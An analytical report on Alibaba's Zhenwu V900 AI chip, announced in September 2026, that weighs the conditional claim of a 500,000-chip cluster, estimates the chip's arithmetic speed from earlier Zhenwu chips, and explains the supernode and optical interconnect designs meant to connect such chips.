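# Alibaba's Zhenwu V900 cluster of up to 500,000 AI chips

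## What did Alibaba announce?

Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, unveiled the Zhenwu V900 AI chip on 22 September 2026 in Hangzhou, in the opening keynote of Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference. The chip comes from T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit. *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (The Paper, 澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that the V900 has three times the performance of its predecessor, the Zhenwu M890. A single cluster can expand to 500,000 V900s to train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day.

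A cluster of 500,000 chips would be five times the size Alibaba states for the M890 service it now rents out. Alibaba gave no site, order or completion date for one. It described how large its design can grow rather than a plan to build at that size, and some of the coverage did not clearly separate the two.

### Models, chips and clusters

A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that series. *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip*, by ChinaTechNews.com's staff (2026), reports that Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship language model at the time of the keynote, has 2.4 trillion parameters. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. A large model repeats this process for trillions of pieces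 of text. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed while the chips run a user's request through them to produce an answer.

Training and inference need much the same arithmetic, but they load a cluster differently. The chips in a training run work on one job and have to exchange results at every step, so one slow link can hold up all the others. Inference consists of many smaller jobs, and chips that serve different users hardly need to communicate. Alibaba's statement covered the two uses together, although training one model on half a million chips is much more demanding than using them to answer separate requests.

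Large models do not fit on one chip. At one byte (eight bits) per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max takes up 2.4 terabytes (TB), or 2,400 gigabytes (GB). An M890 has 144 GB of memory, so the parameters alone would need 17 of them.

One way to make such a model cheaper to run is to build it as a mixture of experts. Much of the model then consists of separate sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing step picks a few of them for each piece of text. When Alibaba Cloud first showed its M890 service in July, Zhong (钟, 2026) explained in *阿里云发布灵骏真武M890超节点，支持64卡互联与十万亿参数MoE推理* that this cuts the cost of inference because only a small share of the parameters is used at a time. The model does less arithmetic, but every expert still has to be held in memory, and data has to travel to the chips that hold the chosen experts, so the links between chips matter more.

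Chips are therefore grouped into supernodes, with links so fast that software can treat each group almost as one machine. The links inside a supernode form the scale-up network. In the M890 cloud service, a supernode has 64 chips, up from 16 in the previous generation, and 9,216 GB of memory in total. Messages between chips take less than 150 nanoseconds, according to the specifications in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* (Zhong [钟], 2026). Alibaba Cloud says one of these supernodes can serve a mixture-of-experts model with up to 10 trillion parameters. A model that large fits only if its parameters are stored at low precision. At eight bits each, they would need 10 TB, which is more than the supernode has. At four bits, a format the M890 supports, they need about 5 TB.

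A scale-out network, the slower network of the data center, connects supernodes. A cluster consists of all the chips on one scale-out network that can work on the same job. T-Head says that more than 1,000 V900s can work together as a single system (Jessie Wu, 2026, *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*). With 1,000 chips in each supernode, a cluster of 500,000 would have 500 supernodes, and most pairs of chips could reach each other only over the slower network.

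Engineers tend to give the speed of scale-up links in bytes per second (GB/s, TB/s) and that of data-center networks in bits per second (Gb/s, Tb/s, or just "G"). A byte is eight bits. An M890 exchanges data with the rest of its supernode at 800 GB/s. Alibaba Cloud's latest scale-out network has "800G" ports, according to the press release that Alibaba (2026) issued on the day of the keynote. Each port carries 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second, so the chip's scale-up connection is eight times as fast, provided both figures count traffic the same way. *阿里云真武M890超节点新增中卫可用区，单集群可达十万卡* (Mydrivers [快科技], 2026) gave 51.2 TB/s for a whole M890 supernode, which is 64 chips times 800 GB/s, or about 410 Tb/s.

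### The wording of the 500,000 figure

The Paper reported in Chinese that a single cluster 可扩展至50万张卡, "can expand to 500,000 cards" (Chinese sources usually count AI chips as "cards"). The next clause also begins with 可, "can", and says the cluster can be used for training and inference of frontier models.

The company's English statements are equally conditional. Alibaba wrote in its press release that its new supernode server "can support a supernode cluster comprising up to 500,000 cards". Jessie Wu reported T-Head as saying that one cluster "can scale to as many as 500,000 accelerators" when the chips are used with a newly designed data-center network from Alibaba Cloud.

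Alibaba has committed to making and selling the V900 and to installing it at scale, but not to putting 500,000 of the chips in one cluster. In the same press release, Alibaba says the V900 is "scheduled for mass production and commercial release" in early 2027 and gives Alibaba Cloud a "target" of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. Eddie Wu also said that Alibaba Cloud will deploy the V900 at scale in its data centers, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*.

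Some English-language news reports made the announcement sound more definite than it was. *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032* (Amir, 2026) kept "can scale to" in its headline. *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (Downing, 2026) used "supports 500,000 chip supercluster" in its headline, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the supercluster exists. ChinaTechNews.com's staff reported Eddie Wu as saying that a cluster can hold up to 500,000 chips and that the resulting machine *will* power frontier training and inference, but the Chinese report gives training and inference only as a possible use.

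Downing's headline also attaches the number to the chip, although how many chips can share a cluster depends mostly on the network around them. IT168 (2026), in *加快云上超节点算力规模化供给，阿里云超节点Q4将开新服*, reported a list of features that Wu Jiesheng, who heads elastic computing at Alibaba Cloud, gave for the company's next generation of servers and supernodes, which had yet to be released. He also tied the 500,000-chip limit to the new network, listing it alongside the network's speed and delay. The press release's phrase "supernode cluster" must mean a cluster made up of supernodes, though it could be read as 500,000 chips acting as one machine.

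The 500,000-chip limit Alibaba states for the V900 is an ordinary specification for a Chinese cloud vendor, and on its own it is weak evidence that anyone is about to build a cluster that large. It carries some information, because network engineers have to choose their switches, and the number of switch layers, with a maximum size in mind, and a company content with 100,000 chips would have little reason to design for 500,000. But announcing a limit takes little effort, and Alibaba had announced a higher one only six weeks earlier. In August, as Zhong reported, Alibaba Cloud described the network under its M890 service, HPN 8.0 (High-Performance Network, its series of scale-out designs), as supporting 130,000 chips of mixed types in one cluster and as expandable to the million-chip level. The cluster size it states for the M890 itself is 100,000. Alibaba's rival Huawei was making similar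 claims a year before the V900, when Huawei Cloud (2025) announced that its supernodes "can support a hyperscale cluster running on 500,000 to 1 million cards".

### The timetable

T-Head first gave a date for the V900 on 20 May 2026, when Alibaba launched the M890 at the Alibaba Cloud Summit (Alibaba, 2026). T-Head planned to follow the M890 with the V900 in the third quarter of 2027 and the J900 in the third quarter of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance*. Quartz (2026) gave the V900's date as mid-2027.

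Alibaba announced little new about the V900 chip itself at Apsara in September. The May roadmap already listed the same memory and link speed, and three times the performance of the M890. Alibaba did move mass production and sale up to the first quarter of 2027, about half a year ahead of the roadmap. The 500,000-chip cluster was also new, as it does not appear in TrendForce's account of the May plans.

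Some of the half-year difference may arise because a "launch" on a roadmap and the start of mass production need not be the same event. Still, the M890 launched in May and reached cloud customers in August. With a similar gap, the V900 might have become available to rent only towards the end of 2027 on the old schedule, whereas Alibaba Cloud could plausibly offer it by the middle of that year on the new one. This estimate is based on one earlier chip, and Alibaba has given no date for a V900 cloud service.

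On 19 November, the day Alibaba published its quarterly results, Alibaba Cloud repeated its September statement that the V900 would go into mass production and on sale in the first quarter of 2027, and that a single cluster could expand to 500,000 chips, as Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reported in *中国最强自研AI芯片来了*. It again linked the cluster size to the new network design and again gave no location or date for a cluster.

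As of early December 2026, mass production of the V900 has not begun. Alibaba may have test systems, but any large cluster it runs on its own chips uses the M890 or an older chip.

### What already runs

Alibaba Cloud began selling access to M890 supernodes on 12 August 2026, from its data centers in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. This was the first time it had offered supernodes through its public cloud. Customers rent a unit of 64 chips. T-Head had shown a larger M890 server in May that joins 128 chips, according to TrendForce. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were already running on these supernodes for users in August. Both models have more than 2 trillion parameters. By the time of Apsara, more than a hundred business customers had signed up, Wu Jiesheng said, according to IT168.

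A second location opened on 7 December in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region. Alibaba Cloud had promised it for the fourth quarter. When it opened, the company announced a cluster size of 100,000 M890s.

It is harder to tell whether 100,000 M890s are installed in one place. In September, IT168 described the M890 service as the first 100,000-card supernode cluster in the cloud to use Chinese chips, which suggests that the cluster already existed. The December notice said only that a single cluster "can reach" (可达) 100,000 cards, according to *单集群规模可达十万卡，阿里云公布自研AI算力最新进展* (Chen [陈], 2026). TMTPost (钛媒体) published nearly the same text in *阿里云真武M890超节点实例新增中卫可用区，单集群规模可达十万卡* and labeled it a company announcement, so the number is Alibaba's own. Neither report gives the number of chips installed in Zhongwei or Ulanqab.

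Alibaba has made chips in such quantities, as T-Head had shipped a total of 560,000 Zhenwu chips by the spring of 2026. But that total dates from around the M890's launch and covers the whole series, including the older 810E, so it is little help in estimating how many M890s there are. Later accounts describe the M890's rollout differently. Jessie Wu wrote in September that M890 supernode servers had "already entered large-scale commercial deployment", but Eddie Wu said in The Paper that Alibaba Cloud had begun to install them at scale in its data centers. ChinaTechNews.com reported that the commercial rollout was starting that same quarter.

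Companies have also used the number 100,000 as a marketing milestone before. A year earlier, Alibaba Cloud advertised in *Highlights from Apsara Conference 2025* that Lingjun, the computing platform that includes the M890 service, "brings together 100,000 GPUs", without saying whose chips they were. In July 2026 the Chinese computer maker Sugon exhibited its Dawning 8000 in Shanghai, and China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) described it as the country's first domestically produced 100,000-card supercluster. Sugon's and Alibaba's claims to be first can both be true only because Alibaba's is limited to supernodes in the cloud.

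The safest reading is that Alibaba Cloud's network supports 100,000 M890s in a cluster and that the number installed is not public. Installation may have lagged demand in September. Alibaba Cloud staff at Apsara told Ye (叶, 2026, *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*) that Zhenwu supernodes were in short supply and that the company was building them whenever it had the chips.

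## What is known about the V900, and how much computing would 500,000 of them do?

T-Head's short specification sheet for the V900 lists 216 GB of memory, 1,200 GB/s of bandwidth between chips, and number formats from FP32 (32 bits per number) down to FP4 (four bits), according to ChinaTechNews.com. The sheet omits the chip's computing speed. Figures for the two earlier Zhenwu chips suggest a peak of about 1 PFLOP/s (10^15 arithmetic operations per second) per V900. In peak speed, 500,000 of them would then equal about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The true number could plausibly be half or twice that.

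### Memory and links

The V900 has more memory than the M890, so a model needs fewer chips. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max fits on 12 V900s instead of 17 M890s. Training takes far more memory because the chips must also store, for every parameter, its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter in total. Alibaba plans Qwen models of up to 10 trillion parameters, and training one that large with this setup would take 160 TB, or 741 V900s, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

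A cluster of 500,000 V900s would have 108 petabytes (PB) of memory (500,000 × 216 GB), nearly 700 times as much. Total memory capacity would therefore not limit the training of such a model.

Inference also needs spare memory for the intermediate results of each user's conversation, called the KV cache. This memory can run short on the 810E. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, takes up 1,342 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and sixteen 810Es have 1,536 GB. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* warn that this combination may handle fewer requests at once, and recommend an eight-bit version of the model, which frees about 670 GB. Sixteen V900s would have 3,456 GB.

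Alibaba claims the V900 has three times the performance of the M890, while its memory and the bandwidth between chips are each 50% higher. If arithmetic speed triples, the V900 has half as much bandwidth between chips per calculation as the M890. Software would then have to do twice as many calculations for each byte exchanged, or the chips would spend time waiting for data.

Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA's Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* reproduces T-Head's May roadmap, which covers all three generations. The table combines that roadmap with the V900's new release date and the arithmetic speeds discussed below.

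| | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Q2 2024 | Q2 2026 | Q1 2027 (planned) |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory type | HBM2e | HBM3 | not reported |
| Bandwidth between chips | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Number formats | include 16-bit and 8-bit integer | FP32 to FP4 | FP32 to FP4 |
| Performance claimed by Alibaba | – | 3 × 810E | 3 × M890 |
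| Reported 16-bit speed | 0.123 PFLOP/s | 0.6 PFLOP/s | none |

HBM (high-bandwidth memory) consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A buyer would want to know both its capacity and its bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read it, but coverage of the V900 includes no bandwidth figure. Memory bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does, because a language model has to read every parameter it uses each time it produces a piece of text.

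Other companies publish their chips' memory bandwidth. Google's TPU 8t has 216 GB of memory, the same as the V900, and Lockwood's 2026 notes on the TPU give a bandwidth of 6,528 GB/s and a peak of 12.6 PFLOP/s in FP4. At that bandwidth, the TPU can read its whole memory in about 33 milliseconds. Nobody outside Alibaba can calculate the same figure for the V900, or say how many users one chip could serve.

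There is also no public figure for the V900's power draw. The 810E, a chip two generations older, draws 400 watts according to 21CTO's *Alibaba's PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800*. That figure is second-hand, taken from a September 2025 comparison that cited the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

### Why short number formats help

A chip stores a decimal number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a few digits. The FP32 format uses 32 bits and is precise to about seven decimal digits. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, FP8 uses eight, and FP4 uses four. Four bits allow only 16 combinations, so an FP4 number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

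Most parameters of a real model are small fractions, so these eight sizes would be useless on their own. The MX ("microscaling") formats solve this by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor. In standard MXFP4, a block has 32 four-bit numbers and one eight-bit scale, which averages 4.25 bits per number.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.09. The software picks a scale of 1/64, divides every number in the block by it and rounds each result to the nearest FP4 value. The 0.09 becomes 5.76, which rounds to 6 and represents about 0.094. A 0.02 in the same block becomes 1.28, which rounds to 1.5 and represents about 0.023. A 0.003 becomes 0.19 and rounds to zero. One large number can therefore make small numbers in its block round to zero, and smaller blocks or finer scales reduce this error. T-Head has added scale formats and block sizes for both MXFP8 and MXFP4 on the V900,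 according to ChinaTechNews.com. These should give engineers more ways to keep a model accurate at low precision.

Storing a number in half as many bits halves the memory it occupies and the time it takes to move. It also speeds up arithmetic, because circuits that multiply shorter numbers need far fewer transistors, so more of these circuits fit on a chip. Alibaba Cloud's *GPU-accelerated compute-optimized instance families* lists an Nvidia card whose peak speed nearly doubles with each halving, from 266 TFLOP/s (0.266 PFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic to 530 in eight-bit and 970 in four-bit (FP4).

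Cloud companies already serve very large models this way. NVIDIA reported more than 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip from a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in FP8, and expected to improve on this with its own four-bit format. Training needs more precision because rounding errors can build up over a long run. Engineers usually do most of the multiplications in 16 or eight bits and keep the running totals in 32. Training chips are so usually compared by their 16-bit speed, and a speed given without a format can mislead by a factor of four.

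### What "three times" and "most powerful" could mean

Eddie Wu said the V900 has three times the M890's performance, but published accounts of the keynote don't give a number format or workload for that claim. The next day, Downing noted that "even a theoretical FLOPS figure remains elusive". Peddie (2026) wrote in *Alibaba builds its own AI stack* that Alibaba had not disclosed enough design details or standardized test results for a direct comparison with Nvidia's current chips. Alibaba appears to have published neither since, and no independent tests of the V900 have surfaced, which is normal for a chip that is not yet on sale.

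The tripling could refer to 16-bit arithmetic, FP4 arithmetic, or the speed at which a particular model runs. It can't come just from adding FP4, because the M890 already had it, according to TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026). But ChinaTechNews.com reported that T-Head reworked the V900's arithmetic unit to improve precision in FP8 and FP4, so the largest gains may be in those formats.

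The 810E gives some reason for caution about claims of overall performance. In January 2026, TrendForce relayed a report that the chip surpassed Nvidia's A800 and was comparable to the H20, both of which Nvidia weakened for sale in China. The A800 has a 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s, while the best available figure for the 810E is 123 TFLOP/s, about two-fifths as much. The 810E does have more memory and faster links than the A800, and a ranking that gives these enough weight could put it ahead.

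The claim that the V900 is the "most powerful in China" is easier to believe if it means chips designed in China. Dividing Huawei's published speeds for its Atlas 650E server by the eight Ascend 950DT chips inside gives 0.43 PFLOP/s per chip in 16-bit, 0.80 in eight-bit and 1.56 in MXFP4. A V900 at 1 PFLOP/s would be more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. But the lead could be short, because Huawei presented newer chip technology at its conference the week before Apsara, and the V900 will not go into mass production until 2027. The claim would be much weaker if it included the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, because the V900 is probably about as fast as an H100.

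### Estimating the arithmetic speed

The 810E is the best starting point for an estimate. *Piccolo* (2026), a technical report on a family of small AI models, describes 647 training attempts that used about 6,300 chip-hours on 810Es. To convert these hours into a number of operations, *Piccolo* assumes 123 TFLOP/s per chip in BF16, a figure from a specification table in a reposted presentation. Tripling that figure for the M890 and again for the V900 gives 1.1 PFLOP/s per chip.

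*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by the Ling Team at Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, offers some support. It describes training a large model on five kinds of chip, labeled A to E, and a table lists chip B with 96 GB of memory, a peak of 120 TFLOP/s and no FP8. Alibaba Cloud's *GPU instance families supported by ACS* (2026) includes an unnamed chip that matches the 810E, with 96 GB of memory, 700 GB/s links and groups of 16. The document lists FP16 for this chip but doesn't mention FP8. Chip B is probably the 810E, and if so, two documents put the 810E's speed at about 120 TFLOP/s.

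Neither is an official data sheet, but outsiders often have to rely on unofficial figures for Chinese chips. Huawei never published chip-level specifications for its Ascend 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which relied on a third-party estimate and a range of 353 to 399 TFLOP/s. Ant's chip A falls within that range at 370 TFLOP/s and has the same 64 GB of memory as the 910B.

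The V900's speed can also be estimated from the M890's. Mujtaba put the M890 at 0.6 PFLOP/s in FP16, as did Peddie in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*. Tripling that gives 1.8 PFLOP/s for the V900, but neither writer specified whether their figure is "dense" or "sparse". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, typically two in every group of four, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled, "sparse" speed this allows. AMD's MI300X, for example, has a 16-bit peak of 1,307 TFLOP/s dense and 2,615 sparse, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. Training runs rarely use sparsity, so the dense figure is the relevant one for training.

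The M890's 0.6 PFLOP/s is more likely to be a sparse speed. Mujtaba called the chip comparable to Nvidia's A100, which reaches 312 TFLOP/s dense and 624 sparse, according to a Tom's Hardware article that the forum user erek quoted in *China debuts first 7nm data center GPU to rival Nvidia, AMD*. Only the sparse number is close to 0.6 PFLOP/s. A comparison with the 810E also suggests that the figure is sparse. T-Head advertised the M890 as three times as fast as the 810E. A dense speed of 0.6 would make it nearly five times as fast, while a dense speed of 0.3 would make it 2.4 times as fast, which is closer to the claim. Halving the 0.6 to get a dense speed and then tripling it gives 0.9 PFLOP/s for the V900.

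Comparisons with other Nvidia chips are less helpful because they can't all refer to arithmetic speed. Mujtaba also described the M890 as three times as fast as the H20. Ant's chip E, which matches the H20, has 147 TFLOP/s, which would put the M890 at 0.44 PFLOP/s and the V900 at 1.3 PFLOP/s. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China's NVIDIA alternative push hardens* compared the M890 with the H100 generation, which is faster still.

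All of these estimates rely on Alibaba's claim that the V900 will triple the M890's performance. That claim is somewhat doubtful because T-Head took two years to get from the 810E to the M890, and it plans to deliver the V900, with the same claimed gain, in less than a year.

Three scenarios cover the plausible range. The cluster's peak speed is one chip's peak speed times 500,000. An H100-equivalent is the peak dense 16-bit speed of one H100, 989 TFLOP/s, or about 1 PFLOP/s.

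| Scenario | Per V900, dense 16-bit | 500,000 V900s | H100-equivalents | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 PFLOP/s | 0.25 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 250,000 | "Three times" mostly describes FP8, FP4 or inference, and 16-bit speed rises by about half |
| Middle | 1 PFLOP/s | 0.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 500,000 | The 810E's 123 TFLOP/s is right and triples twice, or the M890's 0.6 is sparse |
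| High | 2 PFLOP/s | 1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1 million | The M890's 0.6 is dense, and the V900 slightly more than triples it |

The middle scenario fits the evidence best, since the two estimates that start from a Zhenwu chip's own speed agree on it once the M890's figure is halved. The low scenario deserves more weight than the high one because it requires only that the word "performance" was used loosely. The high scenario requires treating the M890's speed as a dense figure, which fits poorly with the other figures.

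In the middle scenario, the cluster's peak would be enough to do all the arithmetic in *Piccolo*'s 647 training attempts in about six seconds.

### Why peak speed overstates useful work

A chip reaches its peak speed only when every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. Real programs do not sustain anything close to this. The six-second figure compares two theoretical peaks. *Piccolo* points out that the amount of arithmetic its chips actually did depends on the throughput they achieved.

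The gap is widest when a chip produces text for a single user. With 16-bit numbers, the chip reads two bytes from memory for each parameter and does one multiplication and one addition with it, which is one operation per byte. If a V900 could read its memory at 4 TB/s, the bandwidth Huawei gives for the 950DT, it would do 4 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, or 0.4% of a 1 PFLOP/s peak. Serving many users together helps a great deal because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, but each extra user's KV cache takes up memory.

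Training reuses each parameter across thousands of pieces of text, so it keeps the arithmetic units much busier. Its losses come more from software and from waiting for other chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese hardware as catching up on paper while its software remains bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. An engineer who can't get a fast version of an operation has to use a slow one, and then the chip's peak speed is of little help.

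H100s also fall short of their peak, so the conversion into H100-equivalents is fair as long as both chips fall short by the same percentage. If H100s reached 40% of their peak in a training run and V900s reached only 25%, V900s rated at 500,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of about 310,000 H100s. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has published a measured utilization for the V900.

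## How would the chips be connected?

Scale-up links would join up to 1,024 V900s into a supernode, and a scale-out network would connect about 488 supernodes (500,000 ÷ 1,024) into the full cluster. Judging by Alibaba's figures, each chip could exchange 1,200 GB/s with the rest of its supernode but only about 50 GB/s with the rest of the cluster. The M890 service already uses a smaller version of this arrangement. Alibaba has announced the 1,024-chip supernode and the 500,000-chip network but has not reported either in service.

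### Inside the M890 supernode

Connecting every pair of 64 chips directly would take 2,016 links, and each chip would have to split its bandwidth 63 ways. A switch avoids this by taking in data on one port and sending it out on another, so a chip can use its whole bandwidth to reach whichever chip it needs at that moment.

T-Head designed its own switch chip, the ICN Switch 1.0, for the M890. Alibaba says the switch can carry 25.6 Tb/s in total. An M890 supernode's 51.2 TB/s is about 410 Tb/s, so the supernode needs 16 of these switches if Alibaba counts traffic the same way for both chips.

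The switches work in parallel, and every AI chip connects to all of them. In an analysis of the Panjiu AL128, the server design that Alibaba uses for the M890, Alibaba Cloud describes 16 trays of four AI chips at the front of the rack and eight trays of switches at the back. The front and rear trays stand at right angles, so each front tray meets every rear tray and plugs into it without cables. In the example layout, an AI chip has 16 ports, two for each switch tray. At 400 Gb/s each, these ports add up to 800 GB/s, the M890's bandwidth, and a switch with 64 such ports would carry exactly 25.6 Tb/s. The M890 system probably follows this layout, although Alibaba Cloud designed the server for several makers' chips.

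Every message passes through one switch, which helps keep the delay below 150 nanoseconds. The chips can also read and write each other's memory with the same kind of simple command they use for their own. This avoids most of the addressing and packaging that a data-center network adds to each message.

An AL128 rack holds two of these 64-chip groups, one above the other. That probably explains why Alibaba presented a 128-chip M890 server in May but rents out supernodes of 64 chips. Alibaba Cloud would need switches with 128 ports to connect all 128 chips through a single layer.

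Alibaba's bandwidth totals need checking. In May it said the AL128 had internal bandwidth on the order of a petabyte per second (PB/s). But 128 M890s at 800 GB/s each provide only about 0.1 PB/s, a tenth of that. That is about 0.8 petabits per second, so the claim may come from confusing bytes with bits.

### Why larger supernodes need light

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a copper wire, and it weakens faster at higher frequencies. Each lane in these systems carries about 100 Gb/s, and at that speed an ordinary copper cable can carry a signal about two meters. Doubling the speed roughly halves that distance.

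Two meters is enough inside one rack. But Alibaba Cloud's analysis describes a rack of 128 chips as close to its limits in power supply, cooling and space, so a supernode of 256 or more chips has to spread over several racks. Light in a glass fiber loses very little strength over the distance between racks. Fibers are also thinner than copper cables, which matters when thousands of them have to fit behind a rack.

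Other Chinese companies have reached the same conclusion. In July, 财新网's *超节点迈向光互联 壁仞发布下一代1024卡NPO架构超节点* (2026) reported that electrical links were running into limits as supernodes grew and that the chip designer Biren had presented an optical supernode of 1,024 chips.

Optical links also have drawbacks. Lasers cost money, use power and wear out faster when hot. Copper-cable links fail about one-sixth as often as conventional optical links, according to BestHub's *How xPU Scale‑Up Networks Are Redefining AI Training Efficiency*, which reposts material on Alibaba Cloud's scale-up research. Alibaba Cloud also warns that because fibers run in bundles between many chips and many switches, a single broken fiber can force technicians to replace the whole bundle.

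For these reasons, Alibaba Cloud was in no hurry to adopt optical links a year before the V900. In its AL128 analysis, it recommended 128 chips as the most cost-effective supernode and expected 64 to 128 to be enough for most inference over the next three years. It expected optical scale-up links once supernodes reached 256 chips, lanes reached 448 Gb/s, and costs came close to those of copper. The optical server it showed at Apsara in September 2026 has lanes of only about 106 Gb/s. Alibaba Cloud seems to have switched to optical links because it wanted larger supernodes, before lane speeds became too high for copper.

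### Where the optics go

The usual way to send data over fiber is a pluggable module, a small metal case that slides into a socket on the front panel of a server or switch. A technician can swap one in seconds. But the electrical signal must first cross the circuit board to reach the panel, and it arrives so distorted that most modules contain a signal-processing chip to clean it up. That chip uses more power and adds delay. The modules are also bulky, which limits how many fit on a panel.

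Co-packaged optics convert electrical signals to light inside the same package as the processor or switch. This almost eliminates the electrical path, which saves power and allows the highest density. The drawback is that two difficult manufacturing processes have to succeed in one part, and a fault in the optics can put an expensive processor out of use.

Near-packaged optics (NPO) are a compromise in which the optical module sits in its own socket on the circuit board, right beside the chip. This keeps the electrical path short. Because the module is still a separate part, another company can make it and a technician can replace it, although only by opening up the board. Alibaba Cloud preferred NPO for supernodes in its analysis.

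Chinese companies have another reason to choose it. Yang (杨, 2026) explains that leading foreign companies mostly started with co-packaged optics, while Chinese chip designers have limited access to advanced manufacturing and would rather not tie their processors to one optical design. The article, *卡位超节点关键环节，曦智科技SNPO硅光芯片首次亮相云栖大会*, ran in a newspaper's sponsored section and promotes a maker of optical chips, but its argument is consistent with Alibaba Cloud's.

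SNPO is Alibaba Cloud's version of NPO for scale-up links. Most existing NPO designs are meant for ordinary data-center networks, where a little extra delay matters less. SNPO is designed for delays on the order of 100 nanoseconds and uses a module of about 18 by 43 millimeters, according to 看点时报's *全球首发SNPO光互连超节点服务器亮相云栖大会* (2026). The socket also accepts copper connections, so engineers can use copper for short links and light for long ones without redesigning the board.

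The first modules carry 3.2 Tb/s and come in two versions. One uses silicon photonics, in which a silicon chip imprints the data on light from an external laser. The other uses VCSELs, tiny lasers that encode the data by changing their own brightness. The reach in the table is typical for each kind of fiber, not an SNPO specification.

| | Silicon photonics | VCSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber | single-mode | multimode |
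| Laser | outside the module | inside the module |
| Power limit per module | 26 W | 10 W |
| Power per Tb/s | 8.1 W | 3.1 W |
| Typical reach | 500 meters or more | tens of meters |

VCSELs use much less power than silicon photonics, and their reach is enough for a supernode that fills a few neighboring rows of racks. But they sit next to hot processors. With silicon photonics, the laser can sit somewhere cooler and technicians can replace it separately. The longer reach also gives more freedom in where to put the racks.

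A V900's bandwidth of 1,200 GB/s is 9.6 Tb/s, enough to fill three of these modules. The three at each chip would together draw up to 78 watts with silicon photonics or 30 watts with VCSELs. A cluster of 500,000 chips with all its scale-up traffic on fiber would need 1.5 million modules at each end of the links. If the 1,200 GB/s counts traffic in both directions, half as many modules would be enough.

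Such quantities are a good reason to have many suppliers. In early September, Alibaba Cloud and the Open Data Center Committee (ODCC), a Chinese industry group, launched SNPO with Baidu, Tencent and four component makers as an open specification that any company can build to. It covers modules of 3.2, 6.4 and 12.8 Tb/s. According to Yang's article, one supplier, Lightelligence, showed optical chips for the two smaller sizes at Apsara.

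### The AL64 server

Alibaba Cloud launched its first server with SNPO, the Panjiu AL64, on the afternoon of the V900 keynote and called it the world's first SNPO supernode server. Huawei had launched a supernode with near-packaged optics (NPO) five days earlier, so Alibaba's claim depends on the distinction between SNPO and NPO.

An AL64 server holds 64 AI chips, and 16 of these servers can form a supernode of 1,024 chips at full bandwidth, meaning that any half of the chips can send data to the other half at top speed. Many networks can't do this because they are designed to save money.

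The AL64 has 64 optical ports of 800 Gb/s each, for a total of 51.2 Tb/s of optical switching. This figure is in bits, while the 51.2 TB/s of an M890 supernode is in bytes and so is eight times as much. Shared among 64 V900s, 51.2 Tb/s would give each chip 100 GB/s, a twelfth of the 1,200 GB/s the V900 supports, so the figure most likely describes one of several switches in the server. A server full of V900s would need 12 such switches, or six if the 1,200 GB/s counts both directions.

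Connecting 1,024 chips probably takes a second layer of switches. With one layer, every switch would need a port for each of the 1,024 chips, but a 51.2 Tb/s switch has only 512 lanes of 100 Gb/s. With two layers, a message between distant chips passes through three switches instead of one. Alibaba Cloud had dismissed two-layer supernodes as "of little significance" in its AL128 analysis because of the added delay. Light also takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through each meter of fiber, so 20 meters between racks add another 100 nanoseconds. A supernode of 1,024 chips is therefore unlikely to match the M890's 150 nanoseconds between all its chips.

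The AL64 is fairly likely to be the V900's server. Alibaba launched them on the same day, and the AL64's limit of 1,024 chips matches T-Head's statement that more than 1,000 V900s can work as a single system. IT168 also reported that Wu Jiesheng listed SNPO, supernodes of about a thousand chips and the 500,000-chip cluster together as features of the coming generation. But the launch report in 看点时报 doesn't name the V900. It mentions Zhenwu chips in general and describes SNPO as open to several makers' processors.

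*平头哥真武V900性能，真的能对标英伟达高端AI芯片吗？* (硬件小课堂, 2026) places the V900 in a different server, the AL128, along with T-Head's switch, network card and storage controller. This is weak evidence, because the article is labelled as AI-generated from public information. There may also be no contradiction, since an AL128 rack contains two groups of 64 chips, each of which Alibaba Cloud calls an AL64.

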